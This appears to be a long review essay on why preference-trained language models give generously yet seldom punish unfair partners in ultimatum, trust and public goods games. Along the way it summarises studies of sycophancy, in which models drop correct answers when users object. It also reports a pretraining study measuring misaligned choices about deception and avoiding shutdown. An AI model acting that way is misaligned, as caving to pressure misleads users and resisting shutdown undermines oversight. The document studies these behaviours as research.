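
The table extends the calculation to reciprocity by adding invented starting rates for neutral partners and applying the same reward gap to every choice.

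| Choice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shares with a kind partner | 50% | 88% |
| Shares with a neutral partner | 30% | 76% |
| Rejects a stingy offer from a partner | 40% | 8% |
| Rejects the same split drawn by chance | 20% | 3% |

Positive reciprocity falls from 20 percentage points to 12, and negative reciprocity from 20 points to 5. A reward for being kind to everyone therefore raises unconditional generosity but reduces both kinds of reciprocity. Negative reciprocity falls more in this example only because rejection ends up closer to 0% than sharing does to 100%. Training could appear to have specifically reduced a model's tendency to retaliate, even though the raters never treated kind and unkind partners differently.

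*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study models that agree too readily with their users. It shows that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the starting model's answers with that behaviour tend to get more weight from exp(*r*/β). Two of the paper's results complicate the simple explanation about kindness.

Preference training has little effect on a choice the starting model makes almost every time or almost never. If a base model already rejects only 1% of stingy offers, the training in the example above lowers that rate by less than one percentage point. The argument therefore holds only if the base model punishes fairly often, which no experiment has established.

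The other is that stronger training can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every acceptance gets a reward of 1. Most rejections get 0, but one in ten is a thoughtful explanation of why the offer is unfair and gets 3. The average rejection has a reward of only 0.3, so gentle training (β = 2) lowers the rejection rate from 40% to 35%. Stronger training (β = 0.5) gives so much weight to the thoughtful rejections that the rate rises to 79%. The raters' judgements are the same in both cases, so knowing that they prefer acceptance on average is not enough to predict whether the rejection rate will rise or fall.

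Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also stress that optimisation can amplify a bias in the learned reward but does not create one. Whether RLHF makes a model reluctant to punish therefore depends on how the learned reward scores punishment.

### Do raters prefer kindness towards unfair partners?

People do not seem to think that a language model should accept unfair offers. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked a representative sample of Americans how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in a $10 ultimatum game. The responder was either a person or a language model acting on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people believe others approve of. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −1 ("very socially inappropriate")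 to 1 ("very socially appropriate").

| Offer to the responder | A person rejects it | A language model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| $1 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| $3 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| $4 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| $5 | −0.36 | −0.31 |

Participants approved of rejecting offers of $3 or less, whether the responder was a person or a model. Across all the offers, they did not rate a model's rejections significantly lower than a person's (p = 0.17). For the lowest offers, they rated the model's rejections slightly lower, but the differences are about a tenth of a point on a two-point scale, and none is significant after correcting for testing eleven offers. Niszczota and Antoniou's results did not support their prediction that people would object to a machine enforcing fairness.

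Their other experiment, with a British sample, supports the claim about giving. Participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for a dictator, and they judged selfish splits more harshly when a language model made them. When a person gave away the whole £10, the average rating was only 0.13, against 0.78 for giving half, so participants valued equal division and not simply generosity. Raters like them would push a selfish model towards giving half, but they might also teach it to reject a stingy offer.

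The survey does not settle the question, because participants did not rate acceptance. Someone who finds it appropriate to reject $2 may find it even more appropriate to accept, and preference training depends on the difference between those ratings. Raters in RLHF also compare written answers rather than decisions alone. They might mark down a vindictive refusal but approve of a courteous one, which would change the model's tone but not its willingness to punish.

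A literature search found no analysis of how preference datasets or developers' guidelines treat retaliation in games like these. The usual goal of making a model helpful and harmless also does not settle whether it should retaliate, because rejecting a stingy offer harms the proposer, but accepting it on behalf of a user may serve that user poorly.

Even a direct count of raters' judgements might be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often give ratings without having a stable opinion, especially on questions about values. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Whether a dataset appears to favour forgiveness could similarly depend on which raters its developers kept.

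### Traits that no rater chose

A model can acquire a trait in preference training even when the data contain no examples of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces this process in OLMo 3, a model whose checkpoints and training data are public. When a simulated user objected to the model's correct answers to factual questions, it abandoned them 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Later reinforcement learning on checkable problems left the rate about the same.

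Human approval is an unlikely explanation for this rise. In about half of the DPO data, the preferred answer always came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the other answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

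The tendency to give in to objections came from the difference between the two teachers. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained a student only on answers from this pair, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

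The formula for preference training suggests why. If one teacher writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how much likelier the first teacher is to give an answer than the second. Suppose the first teacher rejects 20% of stingy offers and the second rejects 40%. With β = 0.5, a student that initially rejects 40% would end up rejecting about 9%, fewer than either teacher. This calculation assumes the training data include the ultimatum game. Transfer from unrelated prompts could be weaker, but the sycophancy results show that it can still be substantial.

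A developer could therefore make a model reluctant to punish without anyone rating an answer about punishment. The same process could make a model more punitive if the preferred teacher punished more. In the official version of Tülu 3, another open model, sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues retrained that stage with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Both versions used DPO, so the difference must come from the data.

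Accepting a poor offer resembles giving in to a user, but this does not show that the two share a cause. A habit of agreeing also would not explain generosity. In Liu and colleagues' games, for example, OLMo 3's donations hardly changed after SFT.

### Which training stage leaves a preference behind?

Differences between SFT and DPO can also mislead anyone trying to tell when a model's values changed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* trained three base models on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The researchers varied the share of answers from each group in steps of 10 percentage points, so they knew the imbalance in each model's training data.

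When the models answered directly, their opinions on questions covered in training became more one-sided than the training data. The same happened, more weakly, on questions the training had not covered. If this effect extends to economic games, a modest surplus of forgiving examples could produce a strongly forgiving model. But when the models reasoned before answering, their opinions stayed close to the proportions in the data, so the size of such an effect may depend on whether the model reasons first.

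A second round of SFT on balanced data could remove an existing preference, whereas DPO on balanced data left it nearly unchanged. This difference is what the formula predicts. If the data favour neither answer, the reward gap is zero, so DPO multiplies the starting odds by 1 and leaves them as they were. SFT trains the model to match the proportions in the new data, whatever it preferred before. A model that is lenient after DPO may therefore have become lenient during SFT.

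Preferences can also pass from one model to another. In one study, teacher models with opposite political, religious or educational leanings answered 5,000 questions from each of three collections on common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic. Smaller models fine-tuned on those answers leaned towards their own teacher's side on opinion questions in every combination tested. Many developers train on answers from existing models, so a tuned model could inherit a reluctance to punish from an older one. Supervised fine-tuning would then introduce the reluctance, but the original cause would lie in the teacher.

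These experiments measured opinions, not choices with payoffs, so they show how a preference could spread through training but not how a model would treat an unfair partner.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues came closer to that question by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the sequential prisoner's dilemma. They calculated the best choices for a purely self-interested player and for one that gives equal weight to its own payoff and to how well it would do if everyone acted as it does, an idea they took from Kant's ethics. For each player, they wrote 400 examples with step-by-step reasoning and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on them. Neither set included an ultimatum game.

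| Choice as second player | GPT-4o | After selfish training | After moral training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperated after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returned points in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepted an unequal ultimatum offer, all payoffs | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Accepted 20 points when the proposer kept 80 | 96% | 14% | 26% |

Both kinds of training made the model much more willing to reject unfair offers. The morally trained copy still returned most favours but rejected half of the unequal offers.

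This increase in punishment by the fine-tuned models was inconsistent with both sets of values. In these ultimatum games, a rejection leaves each player with 10 points, so a selfish responder should accept an offer of 20. Lu and colleagues state that their Kantian player would accept any offer.

The answer format may explain part of the selfish copy's behaviour. The model gives its choices as a row of ones and zeros. In the selfish training examples, the second digit was always zero, because a selfish player never cooperates with a cooperator. In the ultimatum game, a zero in that position means rejecting the offer. Repeating that zero cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the selfish copy accepted every offer of 40 points and no offer of 15. It also doesn't explain the behaviour of the moral copy, which usually put a one in the second position when it played the prisoner's dilemma.

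The experiment suggests that the values developers intend to teach a model don't reliably predict its willingness to punish. On standard tests, the fine-tuned model resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers much better than the original GPT-4o. A model can therefore become safer in the usual sense while rejecting more unfair offers.

### Moral rewards in repeated games

Reinforcement learning can change cooperation more directly, by adding a moral reward to the points a model earns in a game. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used this approach in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the strategies the model learned also carried over to other games with a similar structure.

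The reward determines whether such training produces generosity or reciprocity. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 100 points but raises the pair's total by 100. A reward based on the pair's total would teach the player to cooperate with everyone, including defectors. A penalty of more than 100 points that applied only to betraying a cooperator would teach the player to cooperate with cooperators but not with defectors. Both rewards are "moral", but only the one based on the total would produce the forgiving behaviour that people attribute to alignment training.

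Later work has shifted the reward from the choice to the reasoning. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes a design in which another language model scores how well a player's reasoning follows a moral rule and whether it supports the player's action. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that similar reinforcement learning can shift choices in dilemmas outside the training set. Its score for agreement with duty-based ethics rose from about 0.21 to 0.66, while agreement with utilitarian ethics ended at 0.27. Duty-based ethics can forbid harming others, but it can also demand that wrongdoers face a penalty, so such a score is weak evidence of how willing a model is to punish.

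None of these experiments rewards a model for giving up points to hurt an unfair partner, so they provide more evidence about cooperation and withdrawal than about costly punishment.

### Does steering towards altruism reduce punishment?

If generosity and leniency came from a single "kindness" setting, turning it up should make a model give more and accept less. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* provides a test of this idea in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the result was the opposite.

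The researchers gave the model two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave away 49.1% of the money in the generous version and 22.1% in the selfish one. By default, with neither word, it gave 46.4%, close to the generous figure. They then compared the model's internal activity in the two versions using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into many simpler features that are easier to interpret.

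A steering vector, a pattern that can be added to the model's activity or subtracted from it, was built from 655 of the features that differed. When the model answered a neutral prompt, adding the vector made it give more in the dictator game, and subtracting the vector made it give less. The effect carried over to other games. As the first player in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

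In the ultimatum game, adding the vector raised both the model's offers as proposer and its minimum acceptable offer as responder, and subtracting it lowered both. Generosity and willingness to punish therefore rose and fell together, which counts against a simple trade-off between them. If preference training mainly strengthened this internal pattern, tuned models should demand more from unfair partners.

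The most likely reason is that the vector represents fairness more than kindness. Adding it moved the dictator's gifts towards an equal split, and some of the features behind it made words such as "split", "half" and "equal" more likely. A player who wants equal shares gives half and expects to receive close to half. This fits the survey, in which participants preferred equal splits to very generous ones and approved of rejecting low offers.

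In every game the model answered with a number, and a larger number always counted as fairer, so the vector might have pushed answers towards 50 rather than made the model fairer. The researchers checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, where steering made almost no difference. But a small push towards 50 would probably not change the answer to a puzzle with only one correct answer. Asking the dictator how much it wants to keep would be a stricter test, because a fairness vector should then lower a selfish player's number.

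Steering also can't show which features preference training changes. Training could strengthen a different feature, such as a tendency to agree, that lowers a model's demands without making it more generous. To find out, researchers could measure how strongly the fairness features activate in the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model.

### Why a possible cause may not be the actual one

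Preference training can probably produce a model that gives readily and punishes reluctantly, but it can also produce other combinations. Knowing that a model went through RLHF or DPO therefore doesn't tell us whether training made it more or less willing to punish.

Most experiments that deliberately change a model also use concentrated data. Lu and colleagues trained on only one game. An ordinary preference dataset contains hundreds of thousands of examples, most of them about unrelated tasks, and their effects on punishment may be weak or cancel out. The rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy doesn't imply that such data shifts every trait.

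Other kinds of training can lead to the same behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated but accepted unequal ultimatum offers, as a self-interested player would.

To show that preference training causes reluctance to punish, researchers would need to intervene in the training itself, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy. They could run DPO three times from the same SFT checkpoint, once with the original data, once with the labels reversed, and once with answers from two teachers that punish equally often. If costly punishment fell with the original data, rose with the reversed labels and stayed level with the matched teachers, the preference data would be the cause in that model lineage, probably because the original teachers differed in how willing they were to punish.

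Outside researchers can run this experiment on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which are open enough. They can't run it on GPT-4o, the clearest example of the asymmetry, because only OpenAI has the model's earlier checkpoints and preference data.

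## Could text about fairness norms explain it instead?

A model could learn to share without alignment training, because its pretraining text contains moral advice, game theory textbooks and reports of experiments in which people divided money. Post-training would then only preserve the pattern. If so, the asymmetry should already appear in base models and should grow during pretraining. It should also be stronger in famous games than in disguised versions of them, and it should change with the language or content of the text. The evidence is incomplete, but it supports this explanation better for giving than for reluctance to punish.

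### Which text would a model repeat?

Several kinds of writing deal with fairness, and a model that imitated them would play differently depending on which it followed.

| Kind of text | Giving | Response to an offer of 10 points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advice and stories about kindness | Share, often equally | Forgive in some, refuse in others |
| Game theory textbooks | Give nothing, offer almost nothing | Accept |
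| Reports of experiments with people | Give 28% as a dictator, offer 40% in the ultimatum game | Often reject |
| Stories about revenge and just punishment | Varies | Reject |

The averages for people are the benchmarks in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). No single row describes GPT-4o, which splits the money evenly when giving and accepts as little as $1 when responding. If this combination came from pretraining text, GPT-4o would have to follow moral advice when giving and the textbook when responding. This is possible, but the explanation then needs a reason for the switch.

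*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) gives the fullest argument that models recall their answers. People have limited attention and memory, so their choices depart from the solution a perfectly rational player would calculate. A language model doesn't need to calculate the solution to a famous game, because the training text contains it. On this theory, models should therefore play the textbook solution where people don't.

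Recalled solutions fit the low rejection rates but not the generous offers. The earlier studies that Teo reviews found that models rejected fewer unfair offers than people did and also made more equal offers. Recalled solutions could explain GPT-5 mini, which offers little and accepts almost anything, better than they explain GPT-4o.

### Base models and pretraining checkpoints

The first prediction is untested for the punishment half of the asymmetry, because the experiment on base models is still missing. The evidence on giving is mixed. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the base models' donation rates ranged from 1% to 48%, even without the three lineages that may simply have preferred one label. Developers use much of the same public web text, so a sharing norm learned from it should have produced more similar donation rates.

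Teo wrote prompts for the public goods game that could test how readily a base model follows a norm. In one version, participants in earlier sessions had usually put 18 to 20 of their 20 tokens in the pot, and in another they had usually put in 0 to 2. Teo reports no results for these prompts. Even a large difference in results between the two versions would show only that base models copy a norm stated in the prompt, not which norm they had learned in pretraining.

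To test the second prediction, researchers would have to give the same games to checkpoints saved at intervals during pretraining. A literature search found no study that did this for giving or punishing. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of sycophancy, offers a partial template. It uses a direction in the model's internal activity to score samples of text from each training stage. For OLMo 3, the average score rises from −0.077 for pretraining text to −0.021 for mid-training text, 0.052 for SFT examples and 0.066 for preference data. Most of the increase therefore comes before the preference stage.

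Such scores describe the training text and may not match what the model does. Blank and colleagues measured OLMo 3's behaviour and found that its tendency to give in to users nearly tripled between SFT and DPO. A study of reciprocity would need to measure both the text and the behaviour, and include easy control questions to separate changes in the model's choices from a growing ability to follow the rules.

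### Famous games in disguise

Changing the payoffs of a familiar game can show when a model is relying on recall. Bin Tareaf did this with twelve open-weight models, using four versions of each game: the original, one with a new story and labels, one that also had different numbers, and one whose payoffs made the well-known result unprofitable.

In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder who wanted the most points should reject anything below 40. Bin Tareaf also gave responders a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games at each level, so that every model faced the important offers.

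Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason placed its limit where the new payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 or more. Qwen3-14B moved part of the way, raising the highest offer it usually rejected from 25 to 33. Qwen2.5-14B moved in the wrong direction, lowering its highest usually rejected offer from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

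Qwen3-32B is the most suggestive case. It had no clear limit in the original game, but when rejection earned it 40 points, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, so Bin Tareaf concludes that the model was using a memorised boundary. Careless calculation could produce the same result. Accepting 37 instead of 40 loses only 3 points and accepting 33 loses 7, so a model that compared the payoffs roughly would be most likely to make mistakes on these offers. Repeating the test with 60 points for rejection would help distinguish the explanations, because a memorised limit should stay near 30 while a calculated one should move towards 60.

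Better evidence of recall comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Bin Tareaf made cooperation the more profitable choice in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. The model seems to have carried over last-round defection from the textbook version of the game.

Other results don't look like recall. When people play public goods games, their contributions usually fall over time, which is one of the best-known findings in experimental economics. Eight of the eleven models that Bin Tareaf could compare began near the human average, but only one reduced its contributions and seven raised them. Models that could name a game when asked behaved no differently from those that could not. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models were on average more selfish under harsh payoffs and more cooperative under mild ones. A single memorised answer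 to the prisoner's dilemma would not produce that difference.

The models' offers suggest a general norm more than memorised data. Seven of Bin Tareaf's twelve models offered between 47% and 51% in the ordinary ultimatum game, and only one matched the human average of 40%. An equal split is a simple rule that a model could learn from many sources besides economics papers. However, three models offered only about a fifth, so not all of them followed this norm.

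A stricter test would use a game that no model has read about. Teo proposes checking that the game's names and exact payoffs are missing from the major public training datasets before running the experiment. Another option is a model that has never read about modern games. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Economists first ran the ultimatum game decades later, but Talkie's training text would include plenty of writing about charity, honour and revenge. If its base version gave half and accepted tiny offers, memorised experiments could not be the reason.

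### What happens when researchers change the text?

The most direct way to test the pretraining explanation is to change the pretraining text and keep everything else the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios on topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown.

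Pretraining text can affect how a model behaves even after tuning. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and this rate fell to 9% when about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on separate questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

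The effect of bad examples was less predictable. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the base model's rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model chose such actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to unwanted behaviour may make it easier to train away. If the same is true of retaliation, adding stories of revenge to the pretraining text could produce a more forgiving assistant. This is a guess, because their experiments did not include economic games.

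*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) comes much closer to testing reciprocity. The researchers wrote matched sets of documents about people using AI that differed only in the users' motives. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, then gave each copy $10 in a trust game and showed it ten earlier exchanges involving the other player. In a control condition, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, but the other player still kept the rest. The table shows how much the models sent.

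| Who decides the return, and the record shown | After documents about helpful users | After documents about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Device, generous record | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative record | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Device, exploitative record | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The device works much like a neutral partner, because it returns as little as the exploitative person but has no ill intent. The model trained on documents about exploitative users sent $7.1 less to the person than to the device. For the model trained on documents about helpful users, the gap was $1.1. Neither model sent more to a generous person than to a device with the same record, but both were already sending most of their money and had little room to send more. The documents therefore changed how the models treated unkind people much more than how they treated kind ones,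 even though the documents described AI use and not economic games.

This is evidence about withdrawal, not costly punishment. The records also describe how the person treated others, rather than how they treated the model. The results were not stable. After only three exploitative exchanges, both models sent nothing to the person. In a repeat with OLMo 3.1, the model trained on documents about exploitative users sent only $2 less to the person than to the device. Kumar and colleagues also started from post-trained models, so their results show that text about people can change reciprocity, but not that ordinary pretraining text created it.

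The prediction about language is harder to test. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses the same repeated prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) combines five languages with five models and ten payoff scales. These designs can detect differences in cooperation but not in costly punishment. A difference between languages could also come from either pretraining text or developers' post-training data, since both vary by language. Running the base model in each language would help separate the two causes.

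### The same text is full of revenge

The main objection to the pretraining explanation is that human writing does not generally recommend putting up with unfairness. Such writing includes revenge tragedies, criminal law, arguments for just punishment and many reports of people rejecting low offers. A model that learned from all of this should often share, but it should also retaliate when unfair treatment warrants it.

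Models seem to have learned about retaliation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines the internal activity of a model playing against tit-for-tat. In one round, words such as "exploit" became prominent early in the model's reasoning, which described the opponent as possibly trying to punish or exploit it. The model then defected, although its opponent was only copying its previous moves. The Chinese word for retaliation was also among the concepts active during play. This rules out the idea that such concepts are missing, though having them doesn't mean that a model will act on them.

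Some tuned models also act on fairness norms. Bin Tareaf let players in a public goods game pay 1 point to remove 3 from another player, and in the median model, at least one player did so in 97% of runs. That figure exaggerates how common punishment was, because a run counts if any of the four players punished even once in ten rounds. Median spending is a better guide, and it was still substantial at 2.5 points per player per round. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never paid to punish. Bin Tareaf did not include a neutral partner, so some of this spending may not have been a response to unkindness.

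Textbooks are the only source that clearly favours accepting unfair offers, and they also favour giving nothing. Pretraining text therefore predicts generosity reasonably well, but it predicts reluctance to punish only if the model gives textbook answers more weight when it is treated unfairly than when it decides how much to give.

Shared web text alone also can't explain why Anthropic's models differ from other companies' models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that Anthropic's leading models cooperate in most final rounds, whereas people typically do so only 10% to 20% of the time and the textbook solution is never to cooperate. The paper attributes this to Anthropic's alignment training, but the company's pretraining data could also be responsible.

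### Pretraining also shapes the judges

Pretraining could influence a tuned model through preference training. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, so the reward model's scores may reflect what the language model learned earlier. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. On a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships.

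The underlying base models showed the same difference. When Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on identical preference data, the gap narrowed, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method.

Two developers could therefore use the same human judgements about retaliation and still reward it differently. Christian and colleagues did not test this, because they scored single words, not decisions in games. But their results make it harder to treat pretraining and alignment training as separate causes, because the reward used in preference training can carry over values from pretraining.

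### Many characters, one assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a way to combine the two causes. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. For reciprocity, this means the base model can play both a forgiving person and a vengeful one, and alignment training makes the forgiving one the default.

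Suppose a base model imitates three characters. A forgiving one gives half and accepts low offers, a proud one gives half and rejects low offers, and a selfish one gives nothing and accepts low offers. If the model plays them 30%, 40% and 30% of the time, it gives half in 70% of games and rejects 40% of low offers. If post-training changes the proportions to 80%, 15% and 5%, the model gives half in 95% of games and rejects only 15% of low offers. It has become more generous and less willing to punish without learning any new behaviour. But if post-training favours the proud character, with proportions of 15%, 80% and 5%, the model still gives half in 95% of games but rejects 80% of low offers.

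Some results fit this account. In Teo's public goods game, the largest tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as textbooks would suggest, but this made no difference to base models of any size. In Liu and colleagues' game about sharing a limited resource, telling models that the game would probably continue also increased their restraint, by 6 percentage points at the base stage, 14 after SFT and 25 at the Aligned checkpoint. In both games, a lesson that the models could have learned in pretraining had more influence after post-training. But the pattern didn't hold in every game, and the models may have learned the lesson during post-training instead.

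Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. The difference between their two main models matched known internal patterns for characters, such as a caregiver at one end and a saboteur at the other. But strengthening or weakening these patterns directly changed the amount sent in the trust game by no more than $0.09, so the patterns seem to have accompanied the change in trust without causing it.

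To tell the combined account from either cause alone, researchers could pretrain two models on text that differs only in how kind characters respond to unfair treatment. In one version they forgive it, and in the other they calmly refuse it. Both models would then go through identical post-training that rewards kindness but contains no examples of retaliation. The explanations predict different gaps in how often the two models reject unfair offers:

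| Explanation | Gap before post-training | Gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text alone | Clear | About the same |
| Alignment training alone | Little or none | Little or none |
| Pretraining supplies characters and post-training selects one | Small, as kind characters are only some of those the model imitates | Larger, as the model now usually plays a kind character |

The gap that Tice and colleagues measured shrank from 36 points to 25 after post-training, which seems to count against the combined account. But they had told their base models to act as an AI assistant, so the prompt may already have selected the character before post-training began.

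An easier test of that possibility would use existing models. Researchers could give a base model the record of a game in which one player is described as a kind and patient assistant, and have it fill in that player's choices. If the model gave half and accepted low offers, as the tuned version does, but rejected low offers when the player was described as proud, then post-training would not have needed to teach it anything new about fairness.

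The account may also fit newer models less well. The announcement of Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether post-training gives a model goals beyond those of the character it plays, and whether longer post-training makes models less like characters from their training text. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, so an experiment on small open models might not settle the question for the largest ones.

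Changing the pretraining text takes a lot of computing, even for small models. Each of Tice and colleagues' full runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. But they got most of the benefit by adding the new documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, so researchers could start the experiment on forgiving and refusing characters from a partly trained model.

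## Do models avoid punishment because it sounds harmful?

A model that isn't forgiving might still leave an unfair partner unpunished, either because punishing sounds harmful or because the model tends to leave things as they are. Experiments outside economic games suggest that fine-tuning can produce both tendencies, but neither fully explains GPT-4o's behaviour.

### Three reasons for a score of zero

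A model that appears to assign no punishment to a partner who treated it badly may have refused to answer. It may have treated the question as a request to cause harm, and the experimenter's program may have recorded the refusal as zero. A model with a milder form of this tendency answers but avoids any option that sounds harmful.

A model that avoids punishment may instead prefer not to act. In psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing.

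Or the model may have considered the punishment and judged that it wasn't worth the cost, because it cares mainly about its own points or has little wish to retaliate. Only this judgement reflects the model's social preferences, meaning how much it cares about other players' payoffs and conduct. Changes to the game should affect the three kinds of model differently:

| Change to the game | Model that avoids harmful-sounding acts | Model that prefers not to act | Model that finds the cost too high |
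|---|---|---|---|
| "Punishment" becomes "fee" | Punishes more | No change | No change |
| Punishing means withholding a bonus | Punishes more | Punishes more only if the bonus lapses by default | No change |
| The victim is a third party | Little change | Little change | Punishes more if it cares about the victim or the norm |
| The model advises a person instead of acting | Little change, or more refusals | Little change | Could go either way, since a person now bears the cost |

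The result of the withholding test depends on what happens by default. Suppose the partner is due a 30-point bonus, and the model can give up 6 points to cancel it. Cancelling sounds milder than taking points away, but it is still an action. If the bonus instead lapses unless the model approves it, doing nothing punishes the partner, and a model that tends not to act will look harsh.

The consumer products in Gu's study demanded more in the ultimatum game when they acted for a person, which is a hint about the last row. A judgement about whose money is at stake could explain that increase, whereas a fixed aversion to rejecting offers would not predict it.

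### Does the label deter punishment?

Teo tested the explanation in the first row of the table by giving the same sanction four names. After each round of the public goods game, Teo prompted the model with the option to "punish" the other players, "deduct from" them, "charge" them or "assign points to" them. The table shows how many of their 20 tokens players contributed in the final round.

| Model size (parameters) | Deduction | Fee | Points | Punishment |
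|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7 billion | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Contributions were highest under "punishment" at three of the four sizes and lowest at the other. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, rather than the connotations of its name, reduces cooperation.

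These figures don't show whether the word deters punishing, because they measure contributions to the pot, not the punishment points that players assigned. A model could assign many "fees" and no "punishments" while contributing the same amount in both versions. Any refusals would also have counted as zeros. The milder labels may not have sounded harmless either, because every version stated that each point removed 3 tokens from the other player.

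The "deduction" column matches the results Teo reports for the punishment game as a whole, so the main experiment apparently used that word. The models' unusual choice of targets, described earlier, therefore can't be a reaction to the word "punish". To test the label's effect properly, Teo would need to compare the average number of points assigned under each label and count refusals separately.

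### "Remove 30 points" or "Do nothing"

The prompts in Li and Shirado's two punishment games never use the word "punish". In both, Option A is to remove 30 points from the offender and Option B is "Do nothing". GPT-4o punished 13% of the time as the victim and 98% of the time as a bystander, which is evidence against both a general reluctance to act and a general aversion to removing points.

The rest of the wording differs in several ways that could matter:

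| | Second-party game | Third-party game |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the stage | "Penalty phase" | None |
| What the offender did | "didn't give" 50 points | "took from" another participant |
| Who can remove points | Both players, at the same time | Only the model |

The heading "Penalty phase" might have discouraged GPT-4o from punishing, though "penalty" is a fairly mild word. The chance that the partner would also remove points might have mattered too. The prospect of losing another 30 points could have made a model more likely to hold on to its own points, or more likely to remove the partner's first.

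Because the offences differ, omission bias could also explain GPT-4o's results through how the model judges the offender. A model that judges harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions would more readily punish someone who took points than someone who failed to give them, even if it had no reluctance to act itself. An experiment could test this by swapping the offences, so that the partner takes points from the model and the other participant only fails to help.

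Li and Shirado used GPT-4o to interpret any reply that was more than "Option A" or "Option B", and they list no separate category for refusals. A reply that objected to penalties could therefore have counted as "Do nothing". But refusals are unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's 87 decisions not to punish as the victim, because it readily removed points as a bystander.

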